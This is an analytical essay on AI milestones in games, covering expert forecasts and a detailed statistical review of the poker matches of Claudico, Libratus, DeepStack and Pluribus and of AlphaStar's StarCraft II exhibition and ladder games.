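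The professionals sound more confident in later accounts. *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), published after the match, quotes Les on the first week's comeback: "We were feeling really confident!" Carnegie Mellon University reported that Jimmy Chou, another of the four, said midway through the match that they had at first underestimated Libratus. Both men may well have remembered correctly, but Les's remark shouldn't be treated as a forecast, because it describes the mood after several days of play. Before the match, he said he didn't know what to expect.

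People outside the project disagreed about what would come next. In January 2017, the South China Morning Post noted that AI had not yet beaten humans at no-limit hold'em with more than two players, but added that "we can't imagine it will be long". After the match, Card Player, a poker magazine, wrote that Libratus would not be able to handle additional players at the table. Two and a half years later, Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, but it was a new program, so its win does not refute Card Player's claim about Libratus. The South China Morning Post gave no date, so it is unclear whether two and a half years fits its prediction.

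Brown and Sandholm answered questions from the public in December 2017, and one reader asked when AI would beat people at the video game Rocket League. In Sandholm and Brown (2017), *Science AMA Series*, they replied that Dota 2 and StarCraft might be among the next steps for their line of research, and that people would use it in all imperfect-information games "probably pretty quickly", which they put at 10 to 15 years. That period begins at the end of 2027. Because the forecast was about their own methods and every imperfect-information game, it was not shown to be too pessimistic when AlphaStar beat MaNa in December 2018 and OpenAI Five beat OG in April 2019. Those two systems used different methods.

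### StarCraft and Dota 2 players

Two StarCraft professionals disagreed about AI's chances against professional players in MIT Technology Review's *StarCraft pros are ready to battle AI*, published before AlphaStar appeared. Byun doubted that AI was ready. He thought programs like AlphaGo were bad at reacting to the unexpected, and that it was still difficult to design one that made both short-term and long-term decisions well. Lee thought a program could beat a professional because it never tires and can act much faster than a person.

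The evidence at the time favoured Byun. In late 2017, a leading professional called Song beat four StarCraft programs in a total of less than 27 minutes, according to Slashdot's *Humans are still better than AI at StarCraft*. One program performed 19,000 actions per minute at one point, so speed alone was not enough to win. Just over a year later, AlphaStar's win over MaNa suggested that Lee was right about the result, although Byun had only described the weaknesses of the AI of his day, without saying how long they would last.

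Zhou Hang, a former StarCraft II champion who had become a researcher at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, was more specific. After AlphaStar's first wins, he predicted that AI would beat the world's best players in about three years, according to Sixth Tone. That period ended in 2022 at the earliest. According to Metaculus, no program had beaten a top-10 player by the end of November 2023, so he was too optimistic unless he made the prediction in late 2020 or later.

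The statements made before the Dota 2 match with OG contain hardly any prediction. OpenAI said that the champions would test its system "at the limits of human ability". Rondina (2019) reported in *OpenAI Five return to face reigning Dota 2 champions OG* that Jesse "JerAx" Vainikka, who played for OG, was curious to see how the machine would find ways to "break the game". Both remarks come from publicity for the event, in which neither side had any reason to say who it really thought would win.

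### Diplomacy before and after Cicero

In February 2021, Yoram Bachrach, who had worked on DeepMind's no-press Diplomacy program, said that the full game would require progress in understanding what other players are thinking, and in how programs communicate their preferences and plans. He said the work was exciting, "but these are early days". *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a post from the day Meta announced Cicero, quotes him in answer to the question of whether people were surprised. He gave no date, so his remark does not show that he expected a much longer wait than the 21 months that passed before Cicero.

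The post could hardly have made the same point with a remark from someone who expected success in 2022. Forecasts collected after the event generally have this weakness, because writers look for statements that seem striking in light of the news and leave out researchers whose predictions were accurate but dull, or who made none.

In June 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern observed, apparently correctly, that the best neural networks could not beat humans even at the version of Diplomacy without messages. Later that year, this became out of date when the program by Gray and colleagues ranked in the top 2% on a popular website. After Cicero, Gwern claimed that success at Diplomacy had been predicted by the "scaling hypothesis", the view that larger neural networks trained with more data and computing power keep gaining new abilities, but not by researchers working on the game. This claim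 cannot be checked without dated predictions from both sides.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses both of Gwern's remarks in *On the Diplomacy AI*, is franker about hindsight. He had made no prediction, and says that nobody who knows the answer can confidently claim they would have got it right. He guesses he would have called Diplomacy hard in the abstract, but would have been much less sceptical had he known that Meta would use five-minute turns and opponents who did not know they were playing a program. One commenter on the essay thought they might have given success at the full game a 30% to 45% chance a few weeks earlier, which is a reasonable estimate but one made after Cicero had succeeded.

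## Poker: matches designed to remove luck

One hand of poker gives almost no information about who plays better. When Libratus beat four professionals in January 2017, its average profit was about a seventh of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start the betting). Luck typically moved the result of a single hand about 14 big blinds away from that average, roughly a hundred times the program's advantage, judging from the significance level that Brown and Sandholm published.

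Researchers usually measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), and Libratus won 147 mbb. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) notes that a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb and that professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb sizeable. With as much luck as in the Libratus match, detecting a 50 mbb advantage at the 95% confidence level would take about 300,000 hands. Few professionals would play that many hands against a computer, so researchers looked for ways to take luck out of the score.

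### Regret matching

All the poker programs in this section derive from one algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation. An action's "regret" is what it would have earned minus what the program's current mix of actions earned on average. The program keeps a running total of regret for each action at each decision point. It then uses a rule called regret matching, which chooses actions in proportion to their totals and ignores any action whose total is negative.

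Suppose a player faces a bet and can fold, call or raise. The table covers two practice hands played by the program and shows the mix of these actions the program would use in the third.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand 1: probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Hand 1: chips earned | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Hand 1: regret | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Hand 2: probability | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hand 2: chips earned | 0 | −6 | −8 |
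| Hand 2: regret | +8 | +2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Hand 3: probability | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The program starts by folding, calling and raising equally often. In the first hand the opponent is bluffing, so raising earns the most. The even mix earns 3 chips on average, which gives raising a regret of 3 and folding a regret of −3. Only raising now has a positive total, so the program raises every time in the second hand, but this time the opponent has strong cards. Folding would have saved 8 chips and calling would have saved 2. The totals become 5 for folding, 2 for calling and 3 for raising, so the program will now fold half the time.

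The program can't see the opponent's cards, so it has to use the same mix of actions against a bluff and a strong hand. The procedure repeats over a huge number of hands and finds a mix that does reasonably well against both.

"Counterfactual" refers to the program's review, after each practice hand, of the actions it could have taken instead and the decisions that would have followed. It can do this because in self-play it knows every player's strategy. In a two-player game, the average of all the strategies it has used approaches a Nash equilibrium, but the latest one may not.

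The average still includes the first, random hands. In the original algorithm, the first round of practice has a 1/T share of the average after T rounds. Early in its training, Pluribus used a version that weights each round by its number, which reduces the first round's share to 2/(T(T+1)). After 100 rounds, that share is 1 in 5,050 instead of 1 in 100.

### Claudico's rounding errors and Libratus's repairs

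No computer can keep totals for every decision point in two-player no-limit poker. Claudico, Carnegie Mellon's 2015 program, used a smaller version of the game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. When a human bet a different amount, Claudico rounded it to one of those sizes.

*My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes a hand in which Claudico, which Ganzfried helped build, put in nearly half of its 20,000 chips and then folded an ace and a four. A call was justified with about a 25% chance of winning, and Claudico had about 33% against its opponent's pair of nines. It folded because it had rounded an earlier raise down and was following a strategy for a much smaller pot, in which it would have put in about 7,000 chips. Ganzfried argues that better rounding would not have fixed the problem, because any version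 of the game small enough to solve must leave wide gaps between bet sizes.

Libratus also began with what its developers called a blueprint, a strategy for a simplified game. The blueprint was detailed in the first two betting rounds and coarse afterwards. In the last round, for example, it sorted 2.4 billion combinations of cards into 1.25 million groups.

When a hand reached the third betting round, Libratus replaced the coarse part of its blueprint with a new strategy for the rest of the hand, computed without grouping cards. This is riskier in poker than in chess, because if a program assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, the opponent can profit by having played differently. Libratus therefore solved a slightly altered game in which an imaginary opponent could, with each possible hand, either play on against the new strategy or take what that hand would have earned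 against the blueprint. The new strategy is at least as safe as the blueprint if playing on never earns the opponent more than taking that amount. Libratus estimated these amounts, but Brown and Sandholm prove that if each estimate is off by at most Δ, a perfect opponent gains at most 2Δ per hand compared with the safest possible re-solving.

In the later betting rounds, Libratus repeated this calculation whenever the opponent bet an amount missing from its simplified game, instead of rounding the bet to an amount in that game. In a small test version of poker, re-solving cut a perfect opponent's possible winnings from 1,465 mbb per hand to 119.

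The first two rounds still involved some rounding, which Libratus reduced each night. It picked out first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from its own, computed responses to them, and added the finished responses to the blueprint by morning. The professionals' search for weaknesses thus determined which ones the program repaired first. Brown and Sandholm stress that Libratus was, to a first approximation, not learning its opponents' habits, and that the repairs would work against anybody.

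Re-solving seems to have mattered more than the blueprint. The blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 computer champion, by 8 ± 15 mbb per hand. With re-solving, Libratus beat it by 63 ± 28. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that Libratus relied on abstraction and game theory, while the rival program DeepStack used deep learning. Dharna and colleagues mistakenly describe Libratus as based on a neural network.

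### Playing the same cards twice

For the Claudico match, the organisers dealt every hand twice, with the cards reversed the second time. They paired the four professionals, and each player received the cards that Claudico held against their partner. The partners sat in separate rooms.

In Ganzfried's example, one human has a pair of aces against the computer's kings and wins $5,000. The other human has the kings against the computer's aces and loses $10,000. Over the two hands, the computer comes out $5,000 ahead with the same cards, so it probably played them better, even though it lost the first hand.

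Mirrored deals cancel much of the luck of the cards, but not the luck of whether a bluff meets a strong hand. Claudico played 80,000 hands between 24 April and 8 May 2015 and lost by 92 mbb per hand. The result was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes it as on the very edge of the statistical test.

Poker players seem to have drawn a firmer conclusion from the 2015 match. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown recalled that people looked at that match and thought AI was "really far away" from being a threat, then were shocked by the margin in 2017. Brown was on the winning side in 2017, but his recollection fits the odds that bettors gave against Libratus. Players may have read too much into the 2015 result, which had a standard error of about 50 mbb.

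In the 2017 match, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in two-player poker, played Libratus for 20 days, again with mirrored deals. The prize money was $200,000. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest depended on how much better he did than the worst of the four. Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand (95% interval roughly 70 to 225) over 120,000 hands and finished ahead of each player. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which means a result this lopsided would occur in about one in 5,000 matches between equally good sides.

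That calculation treats every hand as independent, but good luck in one mirrored hand tends to mean bad luck in its twin. The calculation therefore probably overstates the uncertainty, if anything.

### DeepStack and a statistical correction for luck

DeepStack had beaten professionals a few weeks before Libratus did. Moravčík and colleagues, mostly from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, tested it in an online study between 7 November and 12 December 2016. DeepStack computed its strategy afresh at every decision rather than storing a blueprint. It looked a few actions ahead and used a neural network, trained on millions of randomly generated poker situations, to estimate what each possible hand would be worth from there.

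Moravčík and colleagues recruited 33 players from 17 countries with help from the International Federation of Poker. They asked each to play 3,000 hands, far too few to judge anyone by chips alone. To correct for luck, they used a method called AIVAT instead of mirrored deals.

AIVAT uses the known probabilities of the cards. Suppose one card in four would complete the program's hand. The program estimates that it will win 30 big blinds if the card comes and lose 10 if it doesn't, so its expected winnings before the deal are zero. If the card comes and the program ends up winning 34 big blinds, AIVAT subtracts the 30 that came from the deal and records a gain of 4. If the card doesn't come and the program loses 10, AIVAT adds 10 and records zero.

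These corrections average to zero over all the cards that might have come, so they can't favour either side in the long run, even if the estimates of 30 and −10 are badly wrong. Poor estimates just leave more of the luck in place. The same method works for the program's own random choices, because the probabilities of its bluffs and calls are known, but not for human decisions, whose probabilities are unknown.

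Opponents can't see the program's cards, so they would have acted the same way if it had held a different hand. AIVAT can therefore also average over all the hands the program might have held at that point. *AIVAT* (2016) reports that the whole procedure cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so researchers need only a tenth as many hands. In DeepStack's study, the standard deviation fell by 85%, which had the same effect as playing about 44 times as many hands.

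DeepStack won an average of 492 mbb per hand across 44,852 hands before the correction and 486 after it. The correction greatly reduced the uncertainty, moving the result from about four standard errors above zero to more than 20.

The study's main weakness is its opponents. Moravčík and colleagues accepted people who described themselves as professionals, and only 11 of the 33 finished their 3,000 hands. Only the top three finishers won prizes, so players who fell behind had little reason to continue or to play carefully. Against the 11 who finished, DeepStack won by a smaller but still very large 394 mbb per hand. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), from the team behind Libratus, calls DeepStack's opponents "non-elite". That is a rival's judgement, but a margin almost ten times what professionals consider sizeable also suggests that these were not the best players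 in the world.

Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against a program that knew its strategy and searched for ways to exploit it. Such a program could win more than 3,000 mbb per hand from leading competition programs, four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. It found no way to win against DeepStack. The search was only partial, but the test shows that a poker program can win tournaments against other programs and still have huge weaknesses, which is a good reason to give human opponents plenty of time to look for them.

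### Searching with six players

Libratus could compute a strategy through to the end of the hand because a two-player hand has a manageable number of possibilities left by the third betting round. Each extra player multiplies those possibilities, so Pluribus searches only part of the way ahead and estimates the value of each position where it stops.

A single estimate would fail because opponents can change their play in response, which is also why one-move search fails at rock-paper-scissors. Pluribus's search therefore lets each remaining player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, and versions of it that fold more, call more or raise more. A plan that bluffs with nearly every hand does badly in this search because an opponent can switch to the version that calls more, so the search ends up with a more balanced plan.

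Pluribus calculates how it would play every hand it could hold before it plays the one it has, so that its bets don't reveal its cards.

Limiting the search in this way probably reduced the computing needed by a factor of at least 100,000, according to Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. They computed the blueprint in eight days on one 64-core server, which they estimate would cost about $144 in cloud computing. Pluribus played on two ordinary processors and took an average of 20 seconds per hand against copies of itself, about half the time professionals usually take.

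### The two Pluribus experiments

In the first experiment, five professionals at a time played against one copy of Pluribus, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. They came from a pool of 13, each of whom had won at least $1 million at poker. The pool included all four of Libratus's opponents and Linus Loeliger, whom many players consider the best in the world at this form of the game. The humans knew which player was Pluribus but knew one another only by aliases, which stayed the same so that players could study each other's habits. Brown and Sandholm paid them between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand, depending on their results.

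After the AIVAT correction, Pluribus won 47.7 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25.0. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* puts this at about $480 per 100 hands and quotes Brown as saying that elite professionals aim to beat weaker players by roughly that much.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus is better than its opponents. A two-tailed test, which Moravčík and colleagues used, would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The match also ran 13 hands past the planned 10,000. Brown and Sandholm rightly left these out, but including them would have raised the win rate by 3 mbb to 50.9 mbb, so a good deal of luck remains even after the correction.

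In the second experiment, one human played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands this way, at home. Elias holds the record for World Poker Tour titles, according to Carnegie Mellon University, and Ferguson won the World Series of Poker Main Event in 2000. The copies could not collude, because Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and has no information about who its opponents are. Each man received $2,000, and the one who did better received another $2,000.

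This design allowed a second correction, in which Brown and Sandholm replayed each hand with a sixth copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted its result from the human's. This reduces luck in much the same way as a mirrored deal. Elias lost 40 mbb per hand (standard error 22) and Ferguson lost 25 (standard error 20). Ferguson's loss on its own could easily be bad luck.

| Match | Opponents | Hands | Correction for luck | Program's result (mbb per hand) | Strength of evidence |
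|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 4 two-player specialists | 80,000 | Mirrored deals | −92 | Significant at 90%, not at 95% |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | AIVAT | +486 | Over 20 standard errors above zero |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 two-player specialists | 120,000 | Mirrored deals | +147 | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus, published 2019 | 5 at a time from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | AIVAT | +47.7 | Standard error 25.0 |
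| Five copies of Pluribus, published 2019 | Elias and Ferguson, separately | 10,000 | AIVAT and replayed hands | +32.7 | Standard error 14.9 |

Luck alone would produce Pluribus's results about once in 500 times, if they are treated as two independent tests of whether it beats professionals. This is fairly strong evidence, but much weaker than the evidence for Libratus.

Even the weaker poker results come from better experiments than those in the other three games. The organisers set the number of hands in advance, paid good players to try hard, and could calculate how much luck might have affected the score. By contrast, a best-of-three Dota 2 match produces at most three results. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) still counts the evaluations of Pluribus and DeepStack among the landmark uses of AIVAT.

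### What the matches left out

In all these matches, the researchers gave every player the same number of chips at the start of each hand, so that each hand would be a fresh sample of the same game. Players started with 200 big blinds in the two-player matches and 100 in the Pluribus experiments. Brown and Sandholm note that 100 big blinds is the standard starting amount both online and in casinos. The restriction therefore matters little for ordinary play, where people can buy more chips when they run low.

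In a poker tournament, some players have far more chips than others, the blinds keep rising, and the prizes go to those who last longest. When 3,690 players remained in the 2026 World Series of Poker (WSOP) Main Event, the average stack was about 75 big blinds, based on figures in PokerNews' *WSOP Main Event Payouts Announced* (2026). The event paid 1,382 of its 9,208 entrants. A player who is nearly out of chips and close to a prize may be better off folding a hand that would win chips on average, because going broke would lower their expected prize money by more than doubling their stack would raise it.

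Neither Pluribus nor its opponents faced any of this. The opponents did not know one another's scores, so, according to Brown and Sandholm, they had no incentive to play more cautiously or more wildly to overtake somebody. This made the matches a clean measurement of skill at ordinary poker. The method can in principle maximise prize money as well as chips, but these experiments did not test how well it does so.

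The programs also played only no-limit Texas hold'em. This is the game played in the World Series Main Event, but the series has events in other variants too. Everyone played through a computer, so nobody could read an opponent's face. In a live game, humans might pick up signals from one another that a program would miss, but they would get none from the program. The experiments did not measure how much this would affect the results.

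A more serious complaint is that Pluribus does not target weak players. If someone at the table plays 95% of their hands, a professional will notice and adjust to win more of their money, but Pluribus will not change its strategy. This matters most against amateurs, so the matches against professionals would hardly have revealed it.

Brown and Sandholm reply that a player who departs from a balanced strategy to exploit someone can be exploited in turn, and that existing methods need more hands than a human does to spot a weakness. They also point out that in a two-player game, a balanced strategy still profits when the opponent makes real mistakes. DeepStack's results are consistent with this. It did not adapt to its opponents, yet it won several times as much from a mixed group of professionals as Libratus won from specialists. Pluribus would probably beat amateurs comfortably too, but perhaps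 by less than a good professional would.

This reply is weaker at a table of six, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees anything. Brown and Sandholm explain why with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which several players each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player chooses a spot based on a different equilibrium, two of them may end up side by side. Likewise, a player in six-player poker could follow an equilibrium strategy and still lose because the others were following strategies from different equilibria.

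Brown and Sandholm answer that the right goal with six players is to beat strong humans consistently, regardless of what theory can prove. They add that Pluribus's steady results over 12 days suggest that the professionals could not find a weakness. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the 13 professionals played an average of fewer than 4,000 hands each against Pluribus, whereas Libratus's opponents played 30,000 each and had 20 days to study the program together.

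Brown, however, told Scientific American in *Humans Fold*, "I would certainly characterize that as a superhuman performance." Libratus's results support the claim well for two-player poker. It is probably also true for six-player poker with stacks of 100 big blinds, against people who have limited time to look for weaknesses.

### Well enough to win the World Series of Poker

We would learn almost nothing about whether a program had reached the 2016 survey's poker milestone by entering it in the Main Event and seeing whether it wins, although this would be the simplest test.

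The 2018 World Series of Poker Main Event, held between the Libratus match and the publication of Pluribus, drew 7,874 entrants, according to the Associated Press' *World Series Of Poker's Main Event Draws 2nd Largest Field* (2018). An average entrant had about one chance in 8,000 of winning. One way to see how much skill helps is to treat the tournament as a series of all-or-nothing contests, each of which doubles the winner's chips. A player who starts with one stack out of 7,874 needs to double about 13 times to win everything.

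| Chance of winning each contest | Chance of winning the tournament |
|---|---|
| 50% (average player) | 1 in 8,192 |
| 60% | 1 in 766 |
| 70% | 1 in 103 |

Real tournaments don't work exactly like this, because good players build their stacks in smaller steps and avoid risking everything, but the calculation gives a fair idea of the odds. A player who wins 60% of these contests is more than ten times as likely as the average entrant to become champion, yet has less than a 3% chance of winning even one title in 20 years. A program that entered and lost would have the same result as nearly every great player.

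A win would not prove much either. In 2026, several of the nine finalists had "barely any tournament poker experience", according to Pokerati's *The WSOP Main Event Final Table Starts on Monday* (2026). The chip leader was a 22-year-old who had mostly played low-stakes tournaments. Michael Gagliano, one of the two best-known players at the table, had been in the pool of 13 players who faced Pluribus.

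A program's odds of winning the Main Event also depend on how many people enter. *WSOP Main Event Registration Closes; How Big Did it Get?* (Sofen, 2026) reports that the event typically drew 6,500 to 8,000 players between 2006 and 2022, and a record 10,112 in 2024. A program of fixed strength would therefore have become less likely to win over that period.

A better question is whether a program plays as well as people who have won the Main Event. Pluribus finished ahead of Ferguson, the 2000 champion. It also played Greg Merson, whom Pokerati's *2026 WSOP Main 4th Largest in History* (2026) lists among the former champions. Pluribus was probably better than both at a six-player table with full stacks, and many Main Event winners have been weaker players than the professionals it beat.

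Libratus does not qualify on this reading because it plays only two-player poker. Pluribus would have needed more seats (the Main Event's final table starts with nine players), a wider range of stack sizes, and a way to value prizes instead of chips. But the survey question was when a leading lab could build such a program in less than a year if it chose to. The Pluribus blueprint took eight days and cost about $144, so a large lab could probably have made those changes in well under a year. The milestone was very likely feasible by July 2019, when Brown and Sandholm published their results, and may have been feasible somewhat earlier. A stricter reader could require a program to play whole tournaments with real prize structures, which Pluribus did not do in its experiments.

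## StarCraft II: exhibition matches and anonymous ladder play

DeepMind tested AlphaStar against people in two settings, both less tightly controlled than the poker matches. In December 2018 and January 2019, the program played 11 games against two professionals under rules that favoured it in several respects. Later in 2019, it played more than 300 games on the European ladder, the ranked online competition, under fairer rules, but the server's matchmaking system assigned its opponents.

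### Imitation first, then a league

Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar's neural network to predict a player's next action, using 971,000 recorded games by people in roughly the top fifth of the ladder. This training alone put the program above 84% of ranked players.

The program then improved by playing against other agents, but this worked only because it had human games to build on. In a simplified test on one map, Vinyals and colleagues rated agents on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent scores 418. An agent trained without human games reached 149. One that only imitated human games reached 936, and one that combined human games with reinforcement learning reached 1,540.

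Trial and error works poorly by itself because a new strategy usually fails until all its parts are in place. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units can't switch to aircraft without putting up the right buildings in the right order and then controlling the aircraft well, over thousands of steps. Until it can do all of this, it will lose more often than before, so it learns to avoid aircraft. Vinyals and colleagues therefore rewarded agents for following openings taken from human games and penalised them for straying too far from human play.

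They then trained 12 agents together in a league, four for each of StarCraft's three "races" (Terran, Protoss and Zerg, which have different units and buildings). In each group of four, a main agent was trained to beat everyone, a main exploiter was trained only to beat the current main agents, and the other two were trained to find weaknesses across the whole league. The league also kept frozen copies of these agents as opponents, and had almost 900 of them after 44 days.

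A main agent played its hardest opponents most often. If it beat an opponent in a fraction x of their games, it played that opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x) raised to some power. The table gives a hypothetical example with three frozen opponents and a power of 2.

| Opponent | Main agent's win rate | Weight | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01 | 1% |
| B | 50% | 0.25 | 28% |
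| C | 20% | 0.64 | 71% |

An agent that met all its opponents equally often could keep losing to one rare trick and still have an excellent record. With these weights, the agent practices mostly against that trick until it learns to counter it. In the simplified test, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824, enough to win about three in four games against main agents trained without them.

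The exploiters also show how common rock-paper-scissors cycles are in StarCraft. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million three-agent cycles that included at least one exploiter, with each agent beating the next at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents. The main agents had become harder for other programs to exploit, but a person might still have been able to do it.

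### Ten wins and a loss

On 3 November 2018, someone asked Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the AlphaStar project, whether people could play against the program that day. He replied, "For us, it's still a bit early in the research" (Korzekwa 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for AI Impacts). Less than six weeks later, AlphaStar beat its first professional. Vinyals may just have been cautious in public, but his answer gave outsiders little indication of how close the program was to that win.

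That professional was Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who lost 5–0 on 12 December. TLO normally plays Zerg, but he had to play Protoss because AlphaStar could then play only Protoss against Protoss. Synced (2019) reported that he had practised Protoss for about a hundred games and told a commentator that his level was "not pro level", though probably still in the top percentile of players.

The match a week later was a much better test. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), ranked him among the ten strongest Protoss players. He also lost 5–0. A given player would win all five games against an equal opponent only about 3% of the time, so the score is reasonable evidence that AlphaStar was stronger under those conditions.

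However, all ten games took place on a single map. DeepMind also used a different agent from its league for each game, so MaNa could never use what he had learned about an agent against it in a later game. A human opponent can also change strategies during a five-game match, but usually has habits that carry over between games.

On 24 January 2019, DeepMind revealed the ten results and had MaNa play a live game against a new version, which had to move a camera around the map as people do. MaNa won. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, he scouted carefully and built an army of Immortals, which overpowered AlphaStar's mass of Stalkers. Korzekwa calls the program's handling of its units in that game a blatant failure that MaNa found a way to exploit.

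Newcomb (2019), in *Have Hope, Humanity*, counted one human win in 11 games. That win came in the last game, which was against a different program, so the 11 games shouldn't be combined into one total. A TL.net reader suggested a better headline: "Raw interface AI goes 10-0, camera interface AI goes 0-1".

The loss has at least three possible explanations. Using a camera made the game harder, the new version had trained for only seven days, and earlier versions might have had the same weakness without MaNa finding it in time. Korzekwa thinks the first two mattered most. In support of the second, the agents MaNa faced in December had won 94% of their games against agents with about as much training as the one that lost. But he doesn't dismiss the third, and one live game isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

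### The dispute over speed and sight

Many players thought AlphaStar had won its December games by controlling units faster and more accurately than a person can. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar had averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and had reacted in 350 milliseconds on average.

These averages are misleading because many human actions do nothing useful. Professionals switch rapidly between groups of units even when they have no new orders to give, perhaps to keep their fingers warm. They can also hold down a key to repeat a command many times a second. Korzekwa, who calls himself "not very good" at StarCraft, raised his average from 50 to 130 APM by adding pointless commands and played about as well as before. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts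 of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

Korzekwa therefore looked at what players were doing during their fastest five seconds. He compared AlphaStar's games against MaNa with 15 recorded games between professionals, and separated bursts during battles from the rest.

| Five-second peak | APM |
|---|---|
| MaNa, second game (early, mostly switching between groups) | 615 |
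| AlphaStar, second game (in a late battle) | 495 |
| Professionals outside battle, commonly | 550–600 |
| Professionals in battle, commonly | 200–350 |
| Lowest battle peak found for a winning professional | 215 |
| Lowest peak with which AlphaStar beat MaNa | just under 500 |

In the second game, MaNa had both a higher average and a higher peak number of actions per minute (APM) than AlphaStar. But AlphaStar concentrated its bursts of speed in battles, where it could pull back units, pick out weak targets and use special abilities without misclicking. Korzekwa found six occasions when it averaged more than 500 APM for over five seconds in combat. He could not confidently find any professional who exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat once he excluded repeated clicks and orders to buildings.

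His method was fairly rough. He chose fast players on the advice of forum users, decided for himself which moments counted as battle, and used software whose timings could be off by a few seconds. A careful recount might change the human figures a good deal, but AlphaStar's bursts were both faster and more accurate, so only a very large change would make them look ordinary.

The dispute over what AlphaStar could see was about the camera. In December, AlphaStar received data on every visible unit on the map at once, so it could direct fights in several places without spending actions on moving a camera. It couldn't see through the fog of war, so this wasn't cheating in the usual sense.

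DeepMind answered this objection by training one agent with the whole-map view and one with a camera. After seven days the two had almost equal ratings, both above 7,000 on an internal scale. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than "superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface".

The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. It compared two ways of seeing the map and did not test the effect of click rate, and the ratings came from games against other programs. The camera agent, which supposedly outranked both professionals, lost to MaNa. The evidence better supports Korzekwa's conclusion that AlphaStar's speed was great enough to have substantially influenced the match. Neither side can show who would have won if AlphaStar had been limited to human speed.

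In later tests, Vinyals and colleagues found that the program became weaker when they lowered its speed limit a lot, but also when they raised it. They suggest that an agent allowed more actions may learn to fight more precisely instead of learning more varied strategies. Extra speed can evidently harm an agent's training even though it can make up for poor strategy in a fight.

### Anonymous games on the European ladder

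In July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced that players on the European ladder could opt in to games against an experimental version of AlphaStar. It played anonymously, so its opponents did not know when they were facing it. They played much as they normally would, which removed one of the main weaknesses of an exhibition, and they couldn't prepare for a program.

This version of AlphaStar could play all three races, and it had to use the in-game camera. DeepMind limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. One action might include selecting units, giving an order and choosing a target, so the game's counter could record it as three. By that count, AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute (APM) depending on the race, while human players averaged between 234 and 317. Its peak APM was also lower than theirs with every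 race.

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar at three stages of training. After imitation alone, it had an average matchmaking rating (MMR) of 3,699. After 27 days of league training, it was in the top 0.5% of players. The final version, trained for 44 days, played 30 games with each race.

Vinyals and colleagues calculated AlphaStar's ratings using Blizzard's formula, which converts the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning. They checked their calculation on TLO's last 200 ladder games and got a rating of 6,334 for him. The same formula gives AlphaStar's chance of beating a player with TLO's rating.

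| AlphaStar's race | MMR | Chance of beating a player rated 6,334 |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% |

AlphaStar was therefore the underdog, whichever race it played, against TLO, the professional it had beaten 5–0 the previous December. TLO's ladder rating presumably reflects his usual race, but he played Protoss in that match. In September, before DeepMind published the ratings, Korzekwa had estimated from games players posted online that AlphaStar was winning most of its games against Grandmasters but would not be the favourite in a rematch with TLO.

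By the same formula, a rating based on thirty games has a standard error of at least 130 points, so the Protoss version could easily have been somewhat better than TLO, though the Zerg version was probably worse.

DeepMind's figure of 99.8% refers to the roughly 90,000 players active enough on the European server to have a rank. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported that the program placed in the top 0.15% of them, or about the top 135, and that it beat "all but the very best humans". The comparison excludes players on other regional servers.

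### What was still unequal, and what players thought

AlphaStar still saw and controlled the game differently from people. It received a coarse map and a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with their positions, health and other properties. The list included units hidden behind others on the screen, and details a human has to remember or work out, such as how soon an enemy unit could attack again. But for enemy units outside the camera's view, AlphaStar received little more than their owner and location.

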